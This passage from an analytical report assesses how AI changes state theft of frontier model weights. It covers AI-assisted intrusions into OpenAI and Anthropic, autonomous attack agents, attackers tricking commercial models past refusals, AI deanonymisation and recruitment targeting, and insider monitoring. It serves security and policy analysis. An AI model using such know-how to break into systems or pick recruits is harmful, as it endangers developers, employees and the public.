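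| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hacktron, a security start-up | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and a large code repository | Not thought to be in the repository |
| Anthropic, reported October 2026 | Cathedral, a security start-up | Some sales, personnel and IT systems, and internal messages | Anthropic says no |

Both start-ups were looking for flaws to report under the companies' reward schemes. Hacktron's researchers used Claude to exploit a flaw in a supplier's forum software. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* recounts that one version of the model failed, but Anthropic released a better one that evening, and it succeeded by the next day. The researchers could then read files in a repository that people familiar with OpenAI's systems describe as holding its algorithmic secrets. They stopped after suggesting a harmless change to one file to prove they had been there. OpenAI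 found "limited reads" of private material and fixed the problem.

One of the researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, said in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that the hack took under three days and would have taken him two to three months alone. That suggests AI made the work at least 20 times faster, although the comparison relies on his own estimate and leaves out his two colleagues. The wider project, which also found flaws affecting Slack, Zoom and Meta, took three people two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI use, according to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*.

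Staff at the AI startup Cathedral tried for several days to get into Anthropic and failed. Cathedral's AI agents then found a way in within 12 hours, through other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, according to Inc. Russia, citing a Washington Post report.

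Unlike AISI's tests, this case included active defence. The defenders noticed something, but only after the agents had reached internal messages about Anthropic's models. Neither company has said how many more barriers protected the weights, so it is unclear whether the defenders would have noticed in time to prevent their theft.

The OpenAI repository and the Anthropic messages are better examples of exposed research know-how than of exposed weights. But they show that remote attackers can learn what a thief would want to know before going further, such as who works on what and which systems they use. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have deterred intruders, according to The Indian Express, but AI agents can now search it.

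### Top services may already be near the ceiling

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that the best state hackers already had these skills. Google, Microsoft and FireEye all lost material to human intruders. RAND's experts gave ordinary hacking techniques the highest score for top-priority state operations in 2024, so AI can't raise that score. On this view, a model that solves Zero Energy for $168 is catching up with what China and Russia have been able to do for years.

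The argument that AI adds little to what a state's best hackers can already do is persuasive for a single attack by a top intelligence service on a badly defended company. But it assumes those hackers are skilled enough to break in remotely, so a sceptic who relies on it can't also say that states need insiders.

The reply is weaker once defences improve, because RAND's scores assumed only SL1. Against a better-defended target, even a top service has to find new flaws, link them together and avoid detection, and it has a limited number of people who can do that. If AI did 80 to 90% of the work, as Anthropic estimated for the 2025 campaign, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, assuming their time was the only limit. A service could then pursue several developers, their cloud providers and their suppliers at once.

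That extra capacity would make less difference if the service already assigned its best people to frontier AI targets, as China may well do. Speed would still help China, because a flaw is useful only until someone fixes it, and Hacktron's experience suggests that AI can reduce months of work to days.

AI could also make remote theft harder for a top intelligence service. Such services hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else has found, and a defender that searches its own software with AI may find and fix some of them. Two British pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro. In a two-week exercise, AISI used models to search a copy of its research platform and fixed several real problems. A developer has its source code, network plans and early access to its own best model, all of which an outside attacker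 lacks. But it has to fix the flaws before someone uses them, and it can't directly repair a supplier's software.

A foreign service also can't simply run the models that did best in AISI's tests. It has to trick a commercial model into helping, as the 2025 attackers reportedly did, or use one it controls. A top state may therefore not benefit until some months after the results are published.

### Weaker states gain more

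A state without first-rate hackers has more to gain from AI. It may also lack agents in San Francisco, a front company that sells servers, or people who can enter a data centre. AI can't quickly provide any of those, but it can supply much of the technical skill for a remote attack. Even if the sceptic is right about China, AI could increase the number of states that can steal weights.

The skills are already spreading to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's refusals or monitoring. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the best of these models matched the results that closed models had achieved four to five months earlier on 70 cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months at the start of 2025. Open models were further behind on the simulated networks, and AISI cautions that they may not reproduce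 the more recent jumps. The NCSC's Haigh nonetheless expects them to reach roughly Astra's level in cyber during 2027.

Criminals may need little expertise to run automated attacks. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured the instructions for an AI agent that searches for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan and run break-ins for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The researchers say in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) that the techniques are old, but combining them in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs. Mint reports that, according to the security company ThreatDown, people can buy illicit access to accounts with enhanced cyber abilities for as little as $800.

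The costs also raise doubts about the budgets in RAND's scale, which was set in 2024. The $10,000 that RAND allowed an OC2 attacker would now pay for 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. A real company would be a different challenge, and few attackers can get that model with its safeguards off. But a defence that was adequate against a given budget in 2024 may now be inadequate.

Many attackers can together pose a serious risk even if each one is unlikely to succeed. Suppose ten weaker states each have a 2% chance of stealing a developer's weights remotely. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. If AI raises each state's chance to 10%, the overall chance rises to 65%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because the quality of the developer's defences would affect all ten, so both overall chances would be lower.

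The effect may be smaller for several reasons. Weaker states could already buy hacking tools from commercial spyware companies. Some also have human agents. Saudi Arabia recruited employees at Twitter, and Cuba ran Ana Montes inside US intelligence for years. An AI model that can take over a test network doesn't provide the planning and discipline needed to stay hidden in a real one. Some governments also wouldn't risk a confrontation with the United States to get a model, especially if a free one would match it within a year.

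Still, the sceptic's best evidence doesn't count against the diffusion reply. It concerns top states with large human intelligence services, and doesn't show that a less capable state would have the same alternatives to hacking.

### How secure developers are now

The remaining reply is that the first premise depends on a developer's defences. The premise is false if the developer keeps its weights on internet-connected systems that a skilled intruder can reach, because the intruder can then steal them remotely. It becomes true only as the developer blocks remote theft. How much AI hacking matters today therefore depends on how secure developers are.

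No frontier developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its security on RAND's scale. In 2024, RAND said that frontier companies hadn't fully adopted even the measures it considered urgent, most of which it thought feasible within about a year. Dean's 2025 forecast put most leading American labs at about SL2 until 2026. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended security at roughly SL2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, though the company's actual security may have differed. SL2 is three levels below what RAND thinks could stop a top-priority state operation. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover states that specifically target the company.

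Three researchers using a few thousand dollars' worth of AI reached OpenAI's main code repository. Their resources were closer to RAND's OC2 than to a state operation, so the repository's defences were probably below SL3 in July 2026. The weights may be much better protected, since OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

OpenAI also audited its own security. After the summer's incidents, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the engineers the company had moved onto defence "found a number of serious issues and we fixed them". This suggests that its security has improved since August but had serious flaws before then. Three people familiar with the company told Reuters that it had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its model-testing environments, though OpenAI says it now does.

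Pedhapati thinks many labs are moving too fast to be secure. His company sells security services, so he has a reason to say so, but Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. Gekker and colleagues argue that labs face state threats no company can handle alone, which suggests that good intentions wouldn't be enough.

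All of this evidence is indirect, and the most recent improvements are the hardest to judge from outside. Leading developers were most likely around SL2 or SL3 in 2026, with stronger protection for weights than for code and messages. At those levels, the most capable states can probably steal weights remotely, and better AI would make this cheaper and let more states do it.

### When the remote route closes

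A developer could isolate its best weights, as RAND's August 2026 design would do for finished models. Thieves would then depend more on insiders and physical access, as the sceptic assumes they already do. The F-35 case suggests that isolation can work against remote intruders, even if it is rarely perfect. But a developer can't isolate a model that millions of people are using, so this option is limited to models that aren't in wide use, such as one it considers too dangerous to sell.

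A thief also needs only one copy. Suppose a developer isolates its training cluster but leaves a copy of the same weights on a connected research system. A state could attack the research system remotely and avoid the cluster's guards and vetted staff. The first premise holds only if the developer prevents remote theft of every usable copy, including backups and copies at cloud providers and customers.

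## AI in choosing and approaching people to recruit

Once a developer has blocked remote theft, a foreign service needs a person or a device on the inside, and the sceptic's second premise is that AI barely changes how it gets one. Much of the work of recruitment, from finding candidates to making first contact, happens before a spy has to trust anybody, so the need for trust only partly supports that premise.

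There appears to be no public case in which AI identified someone who then became a spy. There is some evidence that intelligence services are trying AI for this purpose, and more evidence on how well AI does the separate tasks involved.

### Finding people with access and a motive

Intelligence services searched stolen data for useful people long before language models existed. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. The records included answers about debts, relatives abroad, drug use and psychological treatment. US officials blamed China, which denied responsibility. They also blamed it for the theft of hundreds of millions of guest records from the hotel company Marriott.

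In 2020 the magazine Foreign Policy reported that from about 2013 Chinese intelligence had quickly identified undercover CIA officers arriving in Africa and Europe. Former US officials suspected that stolen personal records had made this possible. The report doesn't show that China also used such records to choose recruits.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to build lists of targets from public sources. The group also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and combined stolen guest records with data from guests' devices to decide whom to pursue next. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. The group wanted to hack its targets rather than recruit them, but an intelligence service looking for recruits would begin with a similar list.

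Language models can work with forum posts and comments as well as the tidy databases that older tools needed. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that GPT-4 could guess traits such as location, occupation or income from a Reddit user's posts, and its first guess was right about 85% of the time.

Three years later, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could go further and name the writer. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the identifying details. An AI agent with web search named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent also identified nine of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, although the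 researchers couldn't fully verify those matches.

Lermen and colleagues then built a system to match Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles in bulk. At a setting where 99% of its matches were right, it found 45% of the true pairs, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. People who openly link their accounts are easier to identify than most, as the researchers acknowledge, so the success rate against careful users would be lower.

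An engineer who complains anonymously about a manager or a debt may therefore be easier to find than they think. At those prices, checking 3,000 accounts would cost at most $12,000, a trivial sum for a state. A skilled investigator could spot the same clues, so AI mainly saves labour. That matters most to an intelligence service that wants to look at thousands of people, since one interested in 20 named engineers could already have assigned an investigator to each.

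None of these experiments measured whether AI can tell who would agree to spy. Knowing that someone is in debt helps somewhat, but most people in debt never betray their employer.

Intelligence services still seem interested in using AI to find recruits. Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026) reports that several European services are testing an AI tool that draws on data from Bauman University, which trains Russian military intelligence officers. The tool is supposed to help them identify potential recruits in Moscow's services. Sir Richard Moore, who led Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6 until 2025, reportedly said at a Wall Street Journal event in 2026 that AI helps find people in Russia and elsewhere who might cooperate. His exact words are uncertain because the reports come from BankingNews and the partisan Russian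 site PolitNavigator (*Экс-глава MI6*). Neither report identifies a recruit.

IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that were using ChatGPT to profile particular people. ChatGPT gave the users only public information.

The lack of a confirmed case is hard to interpret because this work is secret. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) concludes that agencies can probably use AI to map relationships and identify targets, and that they do so almost entirely in secret.

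### What a better list is worth

Suppose 1% of a company's 3,000 employees would cooperate with a foreign service. An officer who approaches people at random will succeed about once in 100 attempts. Suppose an AI filter flags 70% of the willing employees and 10% of everyone else. It flags 21 of the 30 willing people and 297 of the other 2,970. About one flagged person in 15 is willing, so approaching a flagged person is almost seven times as likely to work as approaching someone at random.

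These rates are invented, since nobody has published a test of such a filter, but they show why even a mediocre one might be valuable. Although most of the people it flags would refuse and it misses nine who would agree, the officer avoids a great many dangerous conversations.

Each refusal puts the recruiter at risk because the person may report the approach. If 10% of those who refuse report it, the chance of no report after 14 refusals is 0.9^14, or about 0.23. After 99 refusals it is about 0.00003, so approaching people at random looks hopeless compared with choosing them carefully.

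That comparison is too harsh on random approaches, however, because an officer might get lucky and succeed early. Let *p* be the chance that an approach succeeds and *q* the chance that a refusal leads to a report. If the officer can keep trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success before any report is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

This comes to a 9% chance of a quiet recruitment with random approaches and 41% with the filter. A weaker filter that caught only 30% of willing employees would give 23%. So AI selection could make a quiet recruitment several times as likely, far less than the thousands of times that the first comparison suggests.

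All this assumes a large pool of people worth recruiting. The next table uses the same rates but is for a case where only some employees can reach the weights. The officer approaches them one at a time, at random or only if the filter flags them, and stops after the first report.

| Employees worth recruiting | Success before any report, at random | Success before any report, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
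| 3,000 | 9% | 41% |
| 50 | 9% | 24% |
| 20 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 6% | 6% |

If only ten people have access to the weights, the filter adds almost nothing. There is only about a 10% chance that any of them is willing, and the filter may miss the one who is. Restricting access to the weights therefore removes most of the benefit of AI selection, and also reduces insider risk in general. But an intelligence service could also use its list to find people who provide only a foothold, such as office staff or contractors, and there are usually many more of them.

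Reporting by employees helps just as much. If half of those who refuse tell the company, the chance of recruiting one of 3,000 employees undetected falls from 41% to 12%, even with the filter. But someone has to connect the reports, and an engineer may mention a strange consultancy offer to a colleague without thinking to tell the security team.

### Running many approaches at once

An intelligence service can avoid some refusals by getting candidates to approach it. In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, described how Chinese military intelligence does this. According to their bulletin, published in the United States as IC3's *Safeguarding our secrets*, officers or their associates pose as recruiters for consultancies and think tanks and advertise for analysts. They then rank the résumés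 by the applicants' likely access to sensitive information.

A chosen applicant writes a trial report on a harmless subject. The supposed client then asks for more privileged information, and the conversation usually moves to an encrypted app. Payments range from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report. An applicant who drops out early may never realise that a foreign service was involved, and so has no reason to report the approach. Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) notes that Beijing has repeatedly called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

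The agencies don't mention AI, and the officers may be doing all this by hand. But language models already rank résumés and write job advertisements for ordinary employers. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* tells readers to watch for spelling mistakes, generic job descriptions, profile photos that appear elsewhere online, and companies with hardly any web presence. AI would help hide these flaws. A model can correct the spelling and fill a website in an afternoon, and an image generator can supply a face that nobody has used before. Advice to look for such flaws will therefore become less useful. Odd payment methods and requests for "non-public" information should remain good warning signs, since the operation depends on them.

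OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest documented case of AI helping with approaches of this kind. OpenAI banned a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked about individual Americans, professional forums, federal buildings and face-swapping software. The users also used ChatGPT to draft emails in English from a supposed Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. CyberScoop reports that the emails invited state officials and policy analysts in business and finance to paid consultations.

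This looks much like the method in the Five Eyes bulletin, but the targets weren't AI engineers, OpenAI didn't establish that an intelligence service was behind it, and nobody appears to have identified a resulting spy. OpenAI says the group that sent malicious emails to its staff in 2024 did ask ChatGPT for variations on a job recruitment message, but that group was trying to get into employees' computers.

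Criminal scams give a better idea of how many conversations AI can sustain. OpenAI also described a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed interested men to human operators, who used ChatGPT to write and translate emotional messages. Judging by the scammers' own notes, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI couldn't verify the figure. But the scammers only needed each victim to send money, whereas a recruiter needs an engineer to commit a crime and keep quiet about it, perhaps for years.

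In *New Report Shows How China Uses AI* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, predicted that commercial AI would increase the speed, the scale and "possibly the success" of China's online recruitment. The think tank seems right to be cautious about success. An intelligence service could send thousands of messages to employees of a few AI companies, but more messages mean more reports, which the companies could compare. AI is more useful here if it lets a service conduct 50 patient conversations that would once have needed 50 officers.

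A service also takes a risk by using somebody else's model. OpenAI could describe the Nimbus emails because the operators wrote them in ChatGPT. A major service would do better to run a model on its own computers, and OpenAI found evidence of Chinese law enforcement doing this in its online influence campaigns. The cases AI companies publish therefore tend to come from less careful operators.

### How well AI persuades

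The best evidence on whether AI could play the recruiter in a conversation is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford University and AISI. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers first published the results in June and added a follow-up survey in September.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

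The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
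| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to one of the human groups.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had worked for the charity. Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for the fundraisers.

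AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. An AI recruiter posing as a human consultant would have to accept roughly the same limits, because long, instant replies would give it away. On this evidence, an undercover AI might persuade about as well as a champion debater, and a state could run as many copies as it wanted.

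Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This is a reason to doubt that employees would see through a false consultant, though checking claims about housing policy is a different task from checking whether a company exists.

Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Recruiters talk to people repeatedly, which might sustain the effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

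These experiments differ greatly from espionage. Participants had agreed to take part and risked at most £1, whereas an engineer who hands over model weights risks their career and freedom. A good conversation might persuade someone that no single country should control advanced AI, but they might still report the person who asks for the files. The study makes it harder to believe that AI would be bad at opening conversations and changing opinions, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to hand over model weights.

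### False applicants

AI's help is best documented in getting candidates hired. North Korea's remote workers use AI to invent work histories, pass interviews and then do the job. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reports that some operators who could barely write code or communicate professionally in English got and kept technical jobs with Claude's help. This removes an obstacle for North Korea, which previously had to spend years training people for the work.

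OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports similar uses. Accounts used ChatGPT for job applications and to write about the applicant personas. The operators also researched tools that could defeat identity checks in live video meetings.

Even security companies have hired such people. In 2024 the American firm KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be North Korean. He had used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph, and passed four video interviews. KnowBe4 caught him when its software detected his new laptop loading malware, and he took no data.

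Some of these workers have reached sensitive material. US prosecutors say that in 2024 a member of one scheme opened files containing export-controlled military technology at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment. This is the closest public case to an agent taking a job at an AI company to steal from it, but the files were technical documents, and nothing suggests they included a frontier model.

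The few jobs with access to a frontier model's weights are also harder to get. A developer can require these employees to work on site, where an applicant who relies on a face-swapping program and a chatbot's answers would soon struggle. Impostors who work remotely need human help as well. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. She kept their work laptops running in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States.

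China has less need of such tricks. Many of its engineers could apply under their own names, pass any technical interview, and lie only about whom they served. RAND's experts scored placement lower for standard state operations than for top-priority ones, and AI probably narrows that gap by making placement easier for intelligence services that lack suitable people. AI could also help a service place agents with a developer's contractors, where checks may be weaker and more work is remote.

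### What still depends on a human officer

AI could also help in the background while a human officer talks to the target. It could summarise everything the target has written, suggest topics they care about, check a cover story for flaws and play the target in a rehearsal. No public case shows an intelligence service doing this, though it would leave little trace outside the service.

The persuasion study gives some reason to doubt that rehearsal adds much. The 43 debaters who returned for coaching could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours of this they improved by about one point, which could easily have been luck. An officer with a good dossier on the target might gain more, since the debaters had no personal information about the people they talked to.

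Former CIA officer Aaron Brown told TechCrunch that spies pursue ordinary engineers and personal assistants at technology companies as well as executives. In its summary of the article, InternetUA says that AI can assemble dossiers, create convincing accounts and imitate voices, but that psychological attachment is still the main source of influence. The spies often pose as investors, customers or headhunters and befriend their targets, which arouses less suspicion than seduction.

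Moore (2023), then head of MI6, similarly described a "unique bond of trust" between agents and their officers. In the same speech he said technology would never replace human agents, according to City AM's *MI6 chief calls for Russians to spy for UK*. The head of a service built around human agents would naturally say this, but he has a point about handling. A frightened recruit wants to know who will get their family out if things go wrong, and although a chatbot can promise help, somebody else has to arrange it.

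Choosing whom to recruit matters less when spies volunteer. Most of the American spies in the PERSEREC study had volunteered, and agencies encourage people to do so. RUSI's *Poking the Bear* describes how the CIA used a social media video to appeal to disaffected Russian officials, while Moore publicly invited Russians to contact MI6. AI might help a service distinguish real volunteers from undercover police officers, but the service doesn't need AI to find people who contact it themselves.

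The next table separates what is on the public record from what is still a forecast.

| Part of recruitment | AI use on the public record | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Reported use by MI6 and tests by European services | Choosing someone who then becomes a spy |
| First approach | Accounts probably based in China drafted consultancy offers | Recruiting an AI company's employee this way |
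| Building a relationship | Scammers combined chatbots with human operators | A service cultivating many recruits at once |
| Placing an agent | North Korean workers used AI to get and keep jobs | A placed agent reaching frontier weights |
| Preparing and supporting an officer | None found | Better first meetings and cover stories |

The second premise is therefore weak for the early part of recruitment and for false applicants, and fairly strong for the later part. How much this changes the chance of theft depends on where an intelligence service usually fails. AI could raise *h* noticeably if the service struggles to find a willing person among thousands, but it will help much less if the service already knows the 20 people who matter and can't recruit any of them.

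### Using AI to watch staff

A developer can use the same tools to monitor its own employees. An AI system could search access logs and travel records for behaviour that suggests spying. Such systems sometimes work. AGC Communication News' *IA e spionaggio* mentions a North Korean operative who got a remote job at an American cybersecurity firm and was exposed only by an AI agent.

But spies are rare, so false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose one of a company's 3,000 employees is a spy, and the system wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, or about 30 employees. Even if it also catches the spy, only one of the 31 people flagged is guilty. If the company runs the check every month and the errors fall at random each time, it would flag about 340 innocent employees at least once within a year.

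Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports that the Pentagon is turning to AI to check the foreign connections of researchers it funds. Experts warned that a system that misidentifies research partnerships could hide real espionage unless people make the final judgement. Such a system could wrongly clear people as well as wrongly flag them, and an employee it clears may get less scrutiny than before.

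Narrowing the group of people who can reach the weights also helps the developer. If there are only 20, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate flags an innocent person about once every five rounds, and investigators can look into each case properly. A second, independent check with the same error rate would cut the 30 suspects in the larger company to fewer than one on average. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because an unusual but innocent habit, such as working at night, may trigger both checks.

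The company also has better information than a foreign service does. It can see who copied which files, and those records are a better basis for suspicion than an AI's guess about someone's loyalty. The company can also investigate quietly before accusing anyone, whereas a recruiter who approaches the wrong person can't take it back.

Careless monitoring can also discourage staff from reporting approaches, as can suspicion based on nationality. In the earlier example, if reporting fell from 50% to 10%, a recruiter's chance of succeeding without being reported would rise from 12% to 41%.

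## Operations that combine remote intrusion with an insider or physical access

Intelligence services often combine hacking with human access, though the sceptical argument treats them as alternative ways to steal weights. In a human-enabled operation, a person inside or near the target performs at least one step of a technical attack, and software or distant hackers do the rest. If a state stole weights this way, better hacking by AI could matter even though the theft still needed a person.

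### Stuxnet and the isolated plant

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The security company Symantec estimated in its *Stuxnet dossier* that writing the malware may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. Somebody still had to get the code into the plant, and Symantec thought the attackers might have used an insider, or a contractor who may not have known what they were carrying.

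Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, cited intelligence sources who said that an Iranian engineer working for the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got Stuxnet into an Iranian nuclear facility. He reportedly posed as a mechanic from a front company, collected information that helped the developers, and later brought the malware in on a USB drive. Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* mentions another possibility from the same investigation, that he infected the computer of a second engineer, who unknowingly passed the code on to the control systems.

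In January 2024, after a two-year investigation, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant gave a different identity for the agent. It named Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). He died in a motorbike crash two years after the 2007 operation. De Volkskrant linked the delivery to water pumps he had installed, but Ralph Langner, a German researcher who analysed Stuxnet, objected that a water pump can't carry a copy of the malware.

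The insider's role is therefore widely reported but unproven. In a 2024 answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)*), a Dutch minister cited a legal duty of secrecy and declined to comment on any Dutch involvement. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008), published before Stuxnet was discovered in 2010, discusses a De Telegraaf report that AIVD had run a sabotage operation inside Iran's weapons industry and had recently recalled an agent. So nobody invented the Dutch agent to explain Stuxnet, although the reported operation may not have involved malware.

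Later versions of Stuxnet may have used remote intrusion in place of a recruited insider. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) traces the versions from 2009 and 2010 to five Iranian companies, several of which built industrial control systems, and suggests that the attackers chose them as a way into sites without internet connections. The malware infected a computer at one company only hours after the attackers finished it, which almost rules out delivery by USB drive. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) adds that every infection a Symantec researcher could trace in the malware's logs began outside Natanz. Staff or contractors presumably then carried the code into the plant without knowing it.

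Stuxnet is good evidence that malware can reach isolated machines and act there without instructions. It is weaker evidence about theft, which, unlike sabotage, also requires getting data out. Stuxnet could copy engineers' project files, but these are tiny compared with a frontier model.

### Russian officers who travelled, and then didn't need to

Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, allegedly flew teams to its targets' locations when remote hacking failed to capture log-in details or when a hijacked account had too little access. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes the 2018 indictment of seven officers that contains these allegations. The teams allegedly broke into local Wi-Fi networks with support from colleagues in Russia, then handed the access over to them.

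In September 2016, for example, two officers allegedly compromised the Wi-Fi of a Lausanne hotel hosting an anti-doping conference and used it to reach a Canadian anti-doping official's laptop. Their colleagues used the official's stolen credentials to enter the organisation's network in Canada, so the officers who travelled provided only the initial access. No court has tried these charges.

The four officers the Dutch caught in The Hague in April 2018 were trying something similar at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, they arrived on diplomatic passports, rented a car and parked it next to the organisation's headquarters. They had equipment in the boot for intercepting log-in details over Wi-Fi, with its antenna hidden under a jacket. Dutch military intelligence stopped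 them that afternoon and escorted them out of the country, though Russia called it a routine trip.

The arrests show how much a travelling team can give away, a risk that a hacker who stays in Moscow doesn't run. One man had a taxi receipt for a ride to the airport from a street behind a GRU barracks. A laptop contained traces of earlier work in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia. The men had also researched a chemical weapons laboratory in Switzerland and had already bought train tickets to the country.

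By early 2022 the GRU's hackers had apparently found a way to get close to a target without travelling. In *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*, Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024) describe a break-in that their company, Volexity, investigated and attributed to the same Russian group. The target was an organisation in Washington, and the hackers wanted intelligence on Ukraine (TechTarget, *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*). Volexity first noticed them in February 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion (CyberInsider).

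The hackers had a working password, which was enough to join the organisation's Wi-Fi but not to log in to its internet services, which also required a second proof of identity. So they hacked a nearby organisation and used a computer there that was within Wi-Fi range. TechSpot reports that the chain involved up to three networks and that the hackers kept trying after Volexity discovered them. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Volexity said the method "effectively amounts to a close access operation" without the risk that anyone will identify or detain the operator.

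This attack shows that hackers can exploit physical proximity without travelling, and it didn't depend on advanced AI. AI hacking could make the method easier, since each neighbour is another network to break into. But the method needs a wireless network at the target and a badly defended neighbour within range. A developer's city-centre office may well have both, while an isolated data centre with no Wi-Fi and few neighbours has neither.

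### A permanent staff for combined operations

In October 2014 The Intercept published classified documents from Edward Snowden that describe an NSA unit called TAREX, short for "target exploitation". Its staff carried out clandestine close-access and human intelligence work to support the agency's interception of communications. The documents mention a presence in Germany, South Korea and Beijing, and say the unit's tasks included helping with hardware implants and the supply chain.

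The documents contain too little about particular operations to establish how often the unit succeeded. But they suggest that the NSA treated field support as a regular part of its work rather than a last resort, and Russia's travelling teams apparently did the same. Intercepting equipment on its way to a customer, described earlier, also required both people to handle the boxes and hackers to use the implants later.

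### Attacks that begin with a stranger's trust

A person can also carry out the crucial step of an attack without meeting the attacker. Many companies depend on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept. An attacker who persuades a maintainer to accept malicious code may reach thousands of organisations through routine software updates.

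RAND's example, a backdoor in a common Linux log-in tool, came from such an attack. The attackers put it into XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that the log-in software on some systems loaded. From 2021, an account named Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project. Other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed Lasse Collin, the volunteer who ran the project, to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and released a version with the backdoor in February 2024.

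Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor the following month because log-ins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Many researchers suspect a state because of the patience involved, but nobody has publicly identified who was behind Jia Tan. Researchers have also inferred, but not proven, that the complaining accounts belonged to the same operation.

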